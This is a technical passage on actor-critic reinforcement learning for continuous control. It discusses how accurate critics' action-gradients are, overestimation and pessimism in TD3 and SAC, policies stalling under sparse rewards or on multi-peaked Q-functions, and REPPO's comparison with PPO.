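Agents with the state-reading hypernetwork also learned faster and usually scored higher than agents with standard critics, including a standard critic with about as many weights. That fits the idea that more accurate action-gradients help, although the architecture may have helped in other ways.

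These similarities probably understate the critics' accuracy, because 15 trials give only a rough estimate of the true slope. Suppose a body has six joints, the true slope has length 2, and the returns scatter around the fitted function with a standard deviation of 1. Even a perfect critic would have an average similarity of only about 0.5. With a standard deviation of 5, it would be about 0.1. The similarity is also meaningless in states where the policy already chooses the best action, because the true slope there is zero and has no direction.

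For that reason, Keynan and colleagues also counted the states whose similarity exceeded various thresholds. The hypernetwork did best at every threshold. However, a random direction in six dimensions has a similarity above 0.25 about 29% of the time, so low thresholds are easy to pass by luck.

### A reward paid only near one action

Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, trained a DDPG critic on a task with one state and a single action between −1 and 1. The reward is 1 if the action lies within a small distance of 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Their plots show that the critic's values varied irregularly across the range of actions, which made its slopes noisy. The paper reports no error figures for this test.

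As with the step reward described earlier, the true slope is zero almost everywhere, so even a perfect critic would give a deterministic actor no gradient toward the reward. A critic that smoothed the interval into a broad hill would have the wrong slopes but would lead the actor to the right action.

For rewards like this one, it makes more sense to compare the critic's slope with the slope of the expected reward under a noisy policy than with the exact derivative.

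### Evidence from 2026

Critics have changed since the tests of 2020 and 2021. REPPO's critic, for example, learns from targets that combine several observed rewards and predicts a distribution over value ranges instead of a single number. But there is little direct evidence about the slopes of newer critics. *FERPO* (Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv, 2026) still cites the pendulum test and the hypernetwork paper to support its argument that critics' slopes can be unreliable.

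In *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model*, Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026) tested how well a TD3 critic ranks actions. They trained TD3 to run a simulated office ventilation system with seven actuators, and had a language model propose up to 16 actions in each of 30 states, giving 470 distinct actions. Because the simulator was deterministic, one run per action gave the exact return from taking that action and then letting TD3 control the system until the end of the day.

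Across all 470 actions, the critic's predictions had a correlation of 0.9995 with the true returns. Within a state, the rank correlation averaged only 0.45. The critic ordered 69% of action pairs correctly and picked the best action in 7 of the 30 states, where random choice would average about two. The overall correlation was high because returns differed far more between states than between actions in the same state. A run that starts at 08:20 collects almost a full day of rewards, while one that starts at 17:20 collects 40 minutes' worth.

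This audit was a harder test than training, because about 77% of the proposed actions were unusually far from TD3's own behaviour, whereas actor training uses only the critic's slopes at the actor's own actions. The TD3 controller used 4.5% less electricity than a standard rule-based one and kept temperature and air quality closer to their targets. The critic was therefore good enough to train a useful controller, even though it ranked distant actions poorly.

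Other experiments suggest that gradient errors don't always hold back the final policy. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) compared critics trained on gradients with critics trained only on values. Without added noise, the new gradient-trained critics only matched the others on six simulated bodies.

Sanokowski and colleagues' algorithm, FERPO, trains its critic much as REPPO does, but its actor uses only the critic's values rather than its action-gradients. FERPO scored 897.7 on a suite of 22 control tasks, compared with 891.0 for REPPO, and the two were almost equal on eight manipulation tasks. On four humanoid walking tasks, REPPO scored 34.6 and FERPO 33.2. If REPPO's action-gradients were much less accurate than its values, avoiding them should have helped FERPO more. But the comparison is indirect, because FERPO has its own sampling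 errors, and errors in the critic's values would affect both algorithms.

### Why policies improve despite poor slopes

One explanation is that, as noted earlier, a small update improves the policy as long as its inner product with the true gradient is positive. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) shows that, for small steps of equal length, the expected improvement is proportional to the expected cosine similarity. A similarity of 0.1 therefore gives a tenth of the improvement that a perfect gradient would. Keynan and colleagues suggest that such small gains add up over many updates. But with their standard critic, the average similarity did not stay above zero throughout training, so positive similarity in individual states can't be the whole explanation.

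Errors may also cancel across states. A similarity of 0.1 means that the error is about ten times as long as the true slope, once both vectors are on the same scale. If a batch contained 256 states with the same true slope and independent errors, averaging would divide the error by 16 and raise the similarity to about 0.85. However, the critic uses the same weights in every state, so its errors are unlikely to be independent. If half of the squared error were common to all states, the similarity could not rise above 0.14, however large the batch.

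To see how much of a critic's error cancels, researchers would have to measure it both in individual states and after averaging across states into the actor's parameter gradient. The pendulum and hypernetwork experiments measured it only in individual states.

Averaging over action noise probably helped little in the hypernetwork experiment. To check their method, Keynan and colleagues replaced the true returns with the critic's own predictions and fitted the linear function again. For the standard critic and the state-reading hypernetwork, the fitted slope closely matched the critic's exact slope. These critics were therefore nearly linear over the range of the added noise, and averaging over it would hardly have changed their slopes.

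Finally, the critic may be accurate in the directions that matter to the actor. Keynan and colleagues prove that a small enough update improves the policy on the states in the buffer if the error in the averaged policy gradient is smaller than the gradient itself. This error is measured after the actor's Jacobian converts action-gradients into parameter changes, so errors in directions that the actor's parameters cannot move its actions don't affect the update.

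*FlowDPG* (2026) provides some evidence from real robots that a critic's action-gradient can point toward better actions. It took 50 runs of a policy trained to imitate demonstrations and measured how each short sequence of actions differed from the policy's average choice. On both tasks, differences that pointed along the critic's action-gradient tended to come with more progress. The policy was not trained using the critic, so it had not learned to exploit the critic's errors. But the critic had learned from the same automatic progress score that the test used, and the result covers only situations similar to those runs.

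### Comparing slopes with rollouts

The most direct check is the test described earlier, which changes the action slightly and measures the true return. In a simulator, the test can start from any state. With seven joints and no randomness, it takes 14 runs per state, one in each direction for each joint. It takes far more runs when returns are noisy. The earlier estimate of 560 runs at each of two torques covered only one joint in one state.

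The check requires a lot of simulation when it covers many states. For a related test of score-function gradients on the hopper, *IADD-TR* (2026) used 256 states, 32 runs per state and up to 500 steps per run, which is at most about 4.1 million simulator steps for one set of reference gradients.

A version that needs fewer runs moves the action only forwards and backwards along the critic's gradient. Without noise, this takes two runs per state, whatever the number of joints. If the return rises in the forward direction, the critic's gradient has a positive inner product with the true one. The result doesn't show whether the return would rise much faster in another direction.

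Both versions depend on the size of the change. The effect of a small change is hard to distinguish from noise, while a large change gives an average slope over a wide region. The runs must also follow the policy that the critic is meant to evaluate and use the same rewards, including the entropy bonus for SAC.

Real robots can't return to an exact state, and ordinary data contain only one action per state. *RetraQ* (2026) describes a partial solution called forked rollouts, which repeat the same opening actions to reach a chosen point, vary what the policy does there, and then let the policy finish. *RetraQ* uses these runs to train a critic, but they could also be used to test one. The method covers only a few chosen points and works only if the opening actions lead to nearly the same state each time.

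### Comparing predicted with actual improvement

Another check needs no resets. Before an update, the critic predicts how much the new policy's actions will gain over the old one's, and test runs of both policies then measure the actual gain. In the quadratic example, the wrong critic predicts that moving the mean from 0.7 to 0.4 will raise the return by 0.09, but the move lowers it by 0.27. If returns have a standard deviation of 1, measuring this change with a standard error of 0.03 takes about 2,200 runs of each policy. Single updates usually change the return too little to measure, so the comparison works better over many updates.

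A disappointing result doesn't prove that the critic is wrong, because a new policy also visits different states. Sanokowski and colleagues give a bound for this effect when the critic is exact. Without an entropy bonus, it is

$$\text{actual gain} \;\ge\; \text{predicted gain} - \frac{4\gamma\,\epsilon_A}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D^2$$

where $\epsilon_A$ is the largest possible advantage and $D$ is the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies' action distributions in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon_A = 1$ and $D = 0.01$, the allowance is 3.96, although the predicted gain can't exceed 2. With $D = 0.001$ the allowance falls to 0.04 and the maximum predicted gain to 0.2, so the check is more informative for small policy changes.

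The check also misses a policy that is already stuck, because the critic then predicts no further gain and the policy makes none.

### Ranking nearby actions

A practitioner can also repeat the ventilation audit with actions close to the policy's own. They have to compare actions within each state, since pooling states can produce a correlation near 1 even when the rankings are poor. The audit needed only one run per action because its simulator was deterministic. If returns instead have a standard deviation of 1 and the true slope is 2, two torques 0.1 apart differ in value by only 0.2, and measuring that difference with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 200 runs of each.

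A ranking can show whether the critic assigns higher values to better actions, but not whether its slopes have the right size. The result also depends on which actions the practitioner tries, and a ranking of distant actions is weak evidence of the slope at the policy's own action.

Some easier measurements don't test accuracy. *Echo* (2026) compares one critic's slopes at two actors' actions, but the slopes can agree even when both are wrong. Smooth slopes aren't necessarily accurate either. *POISE* (2026) penalised abrupt changes in a TD3 critic's slopes and reduced rapid oscillation in the actions by an average factor of 5.9, but returns showed no clear change on four of six tasks, rose by 14% on the ant and fell by 11% on the hopper.

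## How does a policy get stuck while the critic keeps learning?

In the earlier examples, the wrong critic never changed, so the policy stopped at the critic's false peak. A real agent keeps gathering data and refitting its critic. Once the policy reaches a false peak, the returns there are lower than the critic predicted, and the refitted critic should no longer have a peak at that action. This correction often works, but it fails when the new data contain too little information about the slope or when the critic's training targets are wrong. A policy can also stop where the critic is accurate, because the true Q-function is flat there or has only a local peak there.

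### How fresh data remove a false peak

In the quadratic example, the true function is $-(a-1)^2$, and a false peak in the critic has drawn the policy to a torque of 0.4. The policy has $\sigma = 0.1$, so the agent keeps trying torques on both sides. The return is −0.49 at a torque of 0.3 and −0.25 at 0.5, while the critic predicts −0.01 for both. After refitting, the critic's slope at 0.4 is close to the true slope of 1.2, and the actor raises the torque. At 0.6 the new data give a slope of 0.8, and the cycle continues until the policy is near 1.

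The spread of the torques matters as well as their number. An agent that always applied exactly 0.4 would learn only that the return at that torque is −0.36. The critic could fit that return by lowering its prediction by 0.36 at every torque, which would leave the peak at 0.4. If the noise in the returns has a standard deviation of 1, estimating the slope with a standard error of 0.3 takes about 1,100 runs at $\sigma = 0.1$ and about 111,000 at $\sigma = 0.01$.

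A replay buffer widens the range of actions the critic trains on because it holds actions from earlier policies, but these lie mostly on the side the policy came from. A policy that climbed from a torque of 0 to 0.4 has left plenty of data on torques below 0.4 and little on those above, where the better torques are. In *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (2019), Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues point out that half of a Gaussian policy's new samples still fall on the side the buffer already covers.

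### When the actions lose their spread

As in the fixed-critic example, a policy that learns its own noise level reduces the noise at a peak of the critic, whether or not the peak is real. With a step size of 0.05, the noise falls to a tenth of its original size in about 22 updates, and the agent then needs a hundred times as many runs to measure the slope. If the critic isn't refitted well before then, the slope at the policy's action depends mostly on how the network happens to fill the gaps between data points.

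DDPG and TD3 avoid this collapse by adding noise of a fixed size to their actions. SAC uses its entropy bonus, which for a Gaussian policy adds $\alpha\log\sigma$ to the objective for some weight $\alpha$. For a critic $-k(a-0.4)^2$, the noise then settles at

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{2k}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.02$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 at a broad peak ($k = 1$) but only 0.01 at a sharp one ($k = 100$). The bonus keeps the noise from vanishing, but the noise can still be too small at a sharp false peak.

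Ciosek and colleagues looked for this in SAC agents learning to control the simulated ant. They plotted the critic and the policy in six randomly chosen states, and in one state the policy was very narrow and sat on a peak of the critic. The plots don't include the true Q-function, so they show that the policy's noise shrank at a peak, but not whether the peak was false.

### When the targets block the correction

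Trying an overrated action directly corrects its value only if the critic learns from actual returns. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls this process corrective feedback and shows that TD learning can block it. If the critic overestimates the next state's value, the target is also too high, and repeating the action only makes the critic fit the wrong target more closely. The critic has to correct the next state's value first, using data from what happens after that state.

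Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a seven-state tree that gives rewards only at the end of each branch. Every run passes through the root, but only a fraction of runs reach any one final state. The critic therefore trains most often on states whose targets depend on the values it has learned least well. Because the states share network weights, a wrong update in one state can also spoil a correct value in another.

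They then tested Q-learning on small problems with known solutions. They supplied every possible transition, so neither missing data nor sampling noise could cause failures. They weighted each transition by how often the current policy would visit it. The value error fell quickly at first but levelled off well above zero, even though the network could represent the correct values. Training on a mixture of past policies' data, as a replay buffer does, led to fewer such failures but was unstable. These problems had discrete actions and no separate actor, so the failures came from the critic's training alone.

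Replayed data cause another difficulty because the target for a stored transition uses the current policy's action in the next state, which the agent may never have tried there. In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with a TD3 agent learning to make a simulated dog walk. They set aside 5% of the transitions for testing, then reset the simulator to the same states and tried the current policy's actions. The critic's TD error was larger on the test transitions than on the training data, and larger still for the current policy's actions. More updates per step of experience increased the critic's overestimation, and severe early overestimates took a long time to fade.

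Their remedy replaces 5% of each training batch with transitions that a learned model of the environment predicts for the current policy's actions. The model makes errors too, but the actor doesn't search for actions where they are large, as it does with the critic's errors. With this change, training remained stable at eight updates per step.

### The actor climbs the critic's errors

Even a critic whose errors average zero becomes too optimistic once an actor climbs it. Suppose the true slope at the current action is $g$ and the critic's slope is $g + e$, where $e$ is a random error with mean zero. The actor moves the action by $\eta(g+e)$. For a small step, the critic predicts a gain of $\eta(g+e)^2$, but the true gain is $\eta g(g+e)$. The difference averages

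$$\mathbb{E}\big[\eta\,e\,(g+e)\big] = \eta\,\mathrm{Var}(e)$$

With $\eta = 0.05$ and an error with a standard deviation of 1, one update makes the critic 0.05 too high on average at the new action. TD learning then copies this error into earlier states. If every time step adds another 0.05 to the target, the total overestimate reaches about 5 with $\gamma = 0.99$.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger prove a related result in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, which introduced TD3. Their proof uses update directions of equal length and assumes that the critic's estimates aren't already too low. They also describe a feedback loop in which the critic overestimates the value of a poor action, the actor moves towards that action, and the critic's targets then include its overestimated value.

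To measure the bias, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG on the hopper and the walker. They averaged the critic's values over 10,000 states and compared the result with actual discounted returns from 1,000 runs of the current policy, started from states in the buffer. The critic's average was clearly too high on both tasks.

Another test suggests that the critic's training becomes unstable when the actor exploits the critic's errors. With a fixed policy, the critic's values converged with or without slow-moving target networks. When the actor was also learning, the values diverged if the target networks changed too fast.

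Only critic errors that vary with the action distort the actor's gradient. A measured value bias is a sign that the actor may be moving toward actions whose values the critic overestimates, but it doesn't give the size of the error in the critic's slope with respect to the action.

### TD3's three remedies

TD3's two critics start from different random weights, so when one overestimates an action's value by chance, the other often gives a lower estimate. Using the minimum of the two in the target replaces overestimation with some underestimation. If the critics have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their minimum is on average 0.56 below the true value. In practice the critics train on the same data and targets, so the minimum can't remove the part of their errors that they share.

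TD3 also adds random noise to the next action when it computes the target, a technique called target smoothing. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and is clipped to between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose the critic has a false peak of height 1 shaped like a Gaussian with a width of 0.05. Averaging over the noise reduces the peak to about 0.24 in the target. The actor can still climb the peak, but much less of the error spreads to earlier states.

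The third change is to update the actor once for every two critic updates, which gives the critic more time to reduce its error before the policy moves again.

Fujimoto and colleagues removed each component in turn and averaged the final returns over ten runs:

| Version | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without twin critics | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
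| Without target smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Without the actor delay | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Without all three | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |

The twin critics made the largest difference on the hopper, walker and ant, but no notable difference on the half-cheetah. When they were the only component added, the half-cheetah's return fell from 8,401 to 6,470. Reducing overestimation therefore helps on some tasks but can hurt on others.

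### The cost of pessimism

Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimation to overestimation because the policy avoids actions the critic underrates, so those errors don't spread through the targets. But because the agent doesn't try these actions, as it does overrated ones, it never gets the data that would show their estimated values are too low.

The minimum of two critics equals their mean minus half the gap between them. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024) describes this as the $\beta = 1$ case of a general rule, the mean minus $\beta$ standard deviations. The rule can create a false peak even if the mean is exactly right. Suppose the two critics agree at the policy's current torque of 0.4, where the true slope is 1.2. Above 0.4 the agent has little data, and the gap between the critics grows by 3 per newton-metre. The lower estimate then has a slope of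 $1.2 - 1.5 = -0.3$ above 0.4, so the actor stays at 0.4. If the policy also learns its noise level, the noise shrinks around this peak, and the agent collects even less data on higher torques. Ciosek and colleagues call this *pessimistic underexploration*.

Optimistic actor-critic (OAC) trains the actor and critic on the lower estimate but gathers data with a different policy. It shifts the mean action in the direction that most steeply increases an upper estimate, which is the mean value estimate plus several standard deviations. In the example, the upper estimate rises steeply above 0.4, so the agent tries higher torques. A limit on the difference between the two policies sets the size of the shift, which in one configuration was 6.86 times $\sigma$ for a single action dimension. That would move the mean action from 0.4 to about 1.09 if $\sigma$ is 0.1. If $\sigma$ has already fallen to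 0.01, the mean action would move only to 0.47, so OAC works best before the noise collapses.

On a simulated humanoid, OAC scored 5,033 and SAC 4,586, with 90% confidence intervals of ±147 and ±117. OAC did somewhat better on the ant and no better on the walker, and the half-cheetah results varied too much to compare. Ciosek and colleagues also shifted the actions along the lower estimate instead. This reduced the return on the humanoid but made little or no difference elsewhere, so the evidence for optimism itself comes mainly from one task.

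Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, found more direct evidence that pessimism can lead to poor data. They shrank SAC's actor to as little as 1% of its usual number of weights and left the critics unchanged. The small actors received less reward, had less random policies and led to lower value estimates. A full-size actor trained on data from a small one also did worse, so the small networks' limited capacity doesn't fully explain the drop. Using the mean or maximum of the two critics' estimates instead of the minimum often restored much of the lost performance, and on one hopping task the small-actor agent then sometimes beat the standard full-size agent.

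Tasdighi, Werge and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring Pessimism and Optimism Dynamics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the best degree of pessimism depends on the task. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) reports that changing the number of critics over which the minimum is taken didn't improve SAC on standard tasks with simulated bodies. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes making the actor's objective optimistic early in training, then reducing the optimism so that it doesn't bias the final policy.

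### A flat critic under sparse rewards

A policy can also stall when the critic is exactly right. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud found this on a task that looks trivial in *The problem with DDPG* (2019). The agent starts at position 0 on a line and moves by up to 0.1 per step. Any move to the left of 0 earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. All other moves earn nothing, and a run lasts at most 50 steps.

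With DDPG's original exploration noise, 94% of training runs learned to move left. That noise is weak at the start of each run, so Matheron and colleagues replaced it with noise that picks a completely random action 10% of the time. Every policy then had at least a 5% chance of earning the reward on its first step. About 1% of 10,000 training runs still failed after 100,000 steps. In every failed run, the actor always moved right at full speed, although the buffer contained rewarded moves to the left.

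The deadlock develops in a few steps:

1. Before the agent finds any reward, random errors in the untrained critic push the actor to one extreme. Matheron and colleagues confirmed this by removing the reward altogether, and the actor still drifted quickly to always moving left or always moving right.
2. If the actor always moves right, the correct value of a move is 1 if it crosses to the left of 0 and 0 otherwise. As the critic learns from the data, it approaches this step function.
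3. At the actor's own action, the step function is flat. The slope is zero, so the actor doesn't change.
4. Because the actor doesn't change, the correct Q-function doesn't change either, and the critic has nothing more to learn.

Matheron and colleagues prove that neither network changes in this situation. For every stored transition, the critic's value already equals its target, so the TD error is zero. When they switched to collecting data with the optimal policy after 20,000 steps, the agents that were already stuck did not recover.

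The same reasoning applies to other deterministic tasks that give a reward only at the end. In these tasks, the value of an action depends on how many steps the policy takes to reach the reward, and that number doesn't change when the action changes slightly. The Q-function therefore consists of flat pieces separated by jumps.

The timing of the first reward strongly affected whether a run succeeded. All the runs that found a reward within 50 steps succeeded. The success rate was 96% for the other runs, and 87% for those that found no reward in the first 1,600 steps. An early reward gives the critic a useful slope before the actor has drifted too far.

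The actor drifted to the right in about half of all runs, so by the argument alone, far more than 1% of runs should have failed. Matheron and colleagues attribute the difference to the critic's approximation error. A neural network usually turns the jump into a gradual slope, which can lead the actor back to the reward. In a failed run they examined, the network had instead learned a dip in value between the actor's action and the rewarded ones.

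Matheron and colleagues found two solutions. One samples 100 actions, picks the one with the highest critic value, and trains the actor to copy it. The other is SAC, whose random actions give the critic's targets some information about nearby actions. Both quickly reached a 100% success rate. The sampling method also beat DDPG on sparse-reward versions of the half-cheetah and a reaching arm, although other problems may have contributed to DDPG's failures there. Na and Lee address sparse rewards by smoothing the Q-function with Gaussian noise.

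Matheron and colleagues argue that TD3 could fail in the same way because it uses the same actor update, but they did not test this. Their proof doesn't apply directly to TD3 because target smoothing makes its critic estimate the value of a slightly noisy policy, and that value isn't exactly flat.

### A Q-function with several peaks

A critic can have accurate slopes everywhere and still lead the actor to a poor action. Suppose the true function is

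$$Q(a) = \max\{\,1 - a^2,\;\; 3 - (a-3)^2\,\}$$

Suppose the value of an action is the higher of two curves, one peaking at action 0 with a value of 1 and the other at action 3 with a value of 3. The curves meet at about 1.17. An actor that starts below this point moves to 0 and stops there, where the value is 2 lower than at the best action. This can happen even with a perfect critic, because the actor follows the critic's slope at its current action, and the slope at 0 doesn't depend on the value at 3.

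Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions*, restricted which actions are valid in tasks with standard simulated bodies, so that the Q-function has separate peaks in the different valid regions. In the restricted inverted pendulum, the agent balances a pole by pushing a cart, but only some ranges of force are valid. If it picks an invalid force, the simulator pushes the cart to the left. In the restricted hopper, the three joint torques must lie inside one of several spheres, and any other choice gives zero torque.

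Their method, SAVO (successive actors for value optimization), trains several actors in sequence. The first is an ordinary TD3 actor that proposes an action $a_0$. The second climbs a modified function:

$$\Psi_1(s,a) = \max\{\,Q(s,a),\;Q(s,a_0)\,\}$$

This raises the value of every action worse than $a_0$ to $Q(a_0)$. In the example, $a_0 = 0$ and $Q(a_0) = 1$, so the lower peak disappears, leaving only the one around 3. The third actor does the same with the better of the first two proposals. The agent then takes the proposal with the highest value under the critic.

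The modified function has its own flat region, which in the example runs from the lower peak to about 1.59. An actor there would have no slope to follow. SAVO therefore trains a neural network to approximate each modified function, fitting it at the best action found so far and at the new actor's proposal. The network is smooth, so it can provide a slope across the flat region. Jain and colleagues prove that the exact functions never gain peaks from one stage to the next, but their proof doesn't cover the learned approximations.

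Choosing the best of several proposals also increases overestimation. If three actions are equally good and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 too high. SAVO keeps TD3's twin critics to limit this, but it drops target smoothing. Nearby actions in these tasks can have very different true values, so smoothing can hide real narrow peaks as well as protect against false ones. Adding the smoothing back reduced performance.

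### SAVO against other actors

Jain and colleagues compared SAVO with six alternatives on seven tasks, using ten runs per task. The alternatives included TD3's single actor, a single actor with extra actions sampled around its output, a set of independently trained actors, and a repeated random search over actions. SAVO had the best overall results. Sampling around one actor's output helped on tasks with large sets of discrete actions but often didn't reach peaks further away.

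In one comparison, the return rose from 1,108 with a single actor to 2,927 and then 3,517 as Jain and colleagues added more actors. The time to choose an action rose from 0.062 to 0.088 and then 0.122 seconds. SAVO also learned faster than TD3 on three tasks with a simulated hand: opening a door, using a hammer and turning a pen. They hadn't restricted the actions in these tasks, so the benefit isn't limited to tasks with artificial obstacles.

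Stochastic policies don't reliably solve the problem. SAC did better than TD3 on some restricted tasks but worse on the restricted hopper and double pendulum. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) removes the actor and uses a critic whose structure makes its highest value easy to find.

It is unclear how common multiple peaks are in ordinary tasks. *DRIVE* (2026) counted them for an automated bidding system. It evaluated a learned Q-function at 100 evenly spaced actions in each of 2,000 randomly chosen states and found at least two peaks in 17.6% of the states. *DRIVE* didn't compare these peaks with true returns, so some may be errors in the learned function.

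### Telling a lower peak from a false one

Jain and colleagues ran several tests to separate the actor's failure from errors in the critic. In one, they took a fully trained SAVO agent with three actors and removed all but the first, keeping the critic unchanged. The return dropped sharply. The first actor had therefore missed the actions with the highest critic values, and those actions really were better.

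The single-actor methods did about as well as SAVO on the unrestricted bodies, which makes poor tuning an unlikely explanation. This doesn't rule out critic error, because the restrictions also make the Q-function harder to learn. In a separate grid-world task, resetting TD3's networks and retraining them from the buffer didn't improve the results, so early training on poor data was probably not the cause there.

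A practitioner with a simulator can look for the cause by repeating the earlier test of small changes to the action in states where the policy has stopped changing, and then trying distant actions that the critic rates higher:

| Situation | Small changes to the action | Distant actions that the critic rates higher |
|---|---|---|
| False peak in the critic | Return rises in some direction | May be better or worse |
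| Flat Q-function | Return stays the same | Return is higher |
| Lower of several true peaks | Return falls in every direction | Return is higher |
| Best action | Return falls in every direction | None, if the critic is accurate |

If the policy is stuck at a false peak, the agent needs a more accurate critic, which may require more varied data or less pessimism. If the Q-function is flat or the policy is at a lower peak, the slope at the policy's action stays zero even with a more accurate critic. The agent then needs a wider search or a different actor update.

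The search for distant actions depends on the critic's accuracy far from the policy, where the critic has the least data. If the critic underrates the higher peak, the search won't find it, and the policy will appear to have reached the best action. Trying some distant actions at random is a check that doesn't rely on the critic, but it takes many runs when there are many joints.

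## When does a well-fit critic improve learning?

Much of the critic error described so far comes from training on old data or on the critic's own estimates. REPPO (Voelcker et al.) reduces both by training its critic only on data from the current policy, discarding that data after each round, and building the targets mainly from observed rewards. It outperformed PPO on two sets of simulated tasks. But PPO neither learns action values nor differentiates them, so this comparison alone doesn't show whether the improvement came from learning action values or from differentiating them.

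### One round of REPPO

Each round starts by running 1,024 copies of the simulated robot in parallel for 128 steps each, which gives 131,072 transitions. The program computes a target for every transition, then goes through the batch eight times in groups of 2,048, updating the critic and the actor on each group. After these 512 updates, it discards the batch and gathers a new one. A full run of 50 million steps has about 380 rounds.

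DDPG, TD3 and SAC usually build each target from one observed reward and the critic's estimate of the rest. REPPO blends targets that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, a scheme called TD($\lambda$):

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\big[\lambda\,G_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\,Q_w(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

Here $r_t$ includes the entropy bonus and $\lambda = 0.95$. Suppose the critic is 10 too high everywhere and $\gamma = 0.99$, which is REPPO's setting for tasks of 1,000 steps. A one-step target is then 9.9 too high, while a TD($\lambda$) target over a long rollout is about 8.3 too high. If the critic fitted its targets perfectly each time, reducing the error to a tenth of its original size would take 13 fits with TD($\lambda$) and 230 with one-step targets. Errors that differ between states, which can give the critic a false slope, shrink at least as fast.

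The targets are noisier, but they need no correction for old behaviour because all the rewards come from the current policy.

REPPO computes its targets once per batch, so it doesn't need a slowly updated copy of the critic to keep them steady. It also drops TD3's twin critics, because Voelcker and colleagues consider pessimism hard to tune without harming exploration. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports that averaging the critics' estimates worked better than taking the lower one in versions of SAC and TD3 built for parallel simulation.

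The critic outputs a histogram over 151 ranges of value. The program turns each target into a narrow bell-shaped histogram and trains the critic with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The critic's value is the average of the range centres, weighted by the predicted probabilities, which is still differentiable with respect to the action. With a squared-error loss, an error of 100 produces a gradient at the network's output 100 times as large as an error of 1 does, whereas the cross-entropy gradient for each output is a difference between two probabilities, so it never exceeds 1 in size.

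Two further additions are layer normalisation, which rescales the activations inside each layer of the network, and an auxiliary task, which trains the critic to predict its own internal features at the next step.

### Keeping the actor near the data

A critic fitted to one batch is reliable only near the actions in that batch. REPPO therefore limits how far the actor can move before the next batch, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new action distributions. While the estimated divergence in a state is below 0.1, the actor follows the critic's slope. Above 0.1, the update does not use the critic and only moves the policy back towards the old one.

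For Gaussian policies with the same $\sigma$, whose means differ by $\delta$ in each of $n$ dimensions, the divergence is $n\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. A limit of 0.1 lets a single torque move by about $0.45\sigma$ per round, or seven torques by $0.17\sigma$ each. In the quadratic example with $\sigma = 0.1$, moving the torque from 0 to 1 would take at least 23 rounds, each with a new batch of data. If the critic has a false peak beyond the edge of the data, the policy can take only a small step towards it before the critic is checked against new returns there.

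The batch also has to contain varied actions, or it carries little information about slopes. REPPO automatically adjusts the weight of its entropy bonus to keep the policy's randomness near a target. The KL limit makes this more important, because if $\sigma$ fell to 0.01, the largest allowed step would fall to 0.0045 and learning would almost stop.

Within these limits, the actor can draw new actions at the stored states, so unlike PPO it needs no importance ratios.

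### REPPO against PPO

Voelcker and colleagues tested REPPO on 23 control tasks from MuJoCo Playground, such as balancing a pole or making a humanoid run, and on eight manipulation tasks from ManiSkill. They trained REPPO and PPO 20 times each and retuned PPO for the 50-million-step budget. They used the same REPPO hyperparameters for every task, except for a few values computed by formula for each one.

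On the Playground tasks, both algorithms usually levelled off after roughly 600 to 800 seconds, and REPPO's normalised return was about 33% higher. Each REPPO update takes more computation, because the networks are larger and the gradient passes through both, but REPPO needs less data to reach a given return. These times are for JAX implementations, and the PyTorch version of REPPO is less competitive on speed.

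The ManiSkill results are less clear. REPPO did better on the median and on the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs, but the confidence intervals for the plain mean were very wide.

The researchers also counted how many runs rose above a score of 0.9 and never fell below it again. By the end of training, about 80% of REPPO runs had done so, and the share of PPO runs was roughly 40 percentage points lower. This count is better evidence than agreement between runs, because it requires returns to be high as well as steady. But a Playground score of 0.9 means 90% of the best return that any of the tested algorithms achieved, so the count would not reveal a shortfall shared by all of them.

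On a third set of tasks, humanoid walking in the IsaacLab simulator, REPPO needed a KL limit of 0.01 instead of 0.1. The single set of hyperparameters therefore doesn't carry over to every set of tasks.

### What happens when the fit gets worse

If REPPO's advantage depends on an accurate critic, it should shrink when the critic has less data. Voelcker and colleagues compared four batch sizes, labelled 130,000, 65,000, 32,000 and 16,000 transitions, while keeping the total number of gradient steps the same. (The settings they list multiply to 131,072, 32,768, 8,192 and 2,048.) REPPO's mean performance fell with each reduction, slightly at first and then steeply, while PPO did best with small and medium batches.

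They argue that a larger batch helps the critic generalise, whereas PPO needs only enough data for a stable gradient estimate. With very large batches, PPO makes so many updates on the same data that clipping stops further progress and the importance ratios become noisier.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data, though. The researchers shrank the batches mainly by shortening the runs from 128 steps to 32 and then 8. With $\lambda = 0.95$, about two thirds of a full target's weight falls on look-aheads longer than eight steps, so the smaller batches also had targets that depended more on the critic's own estimates.

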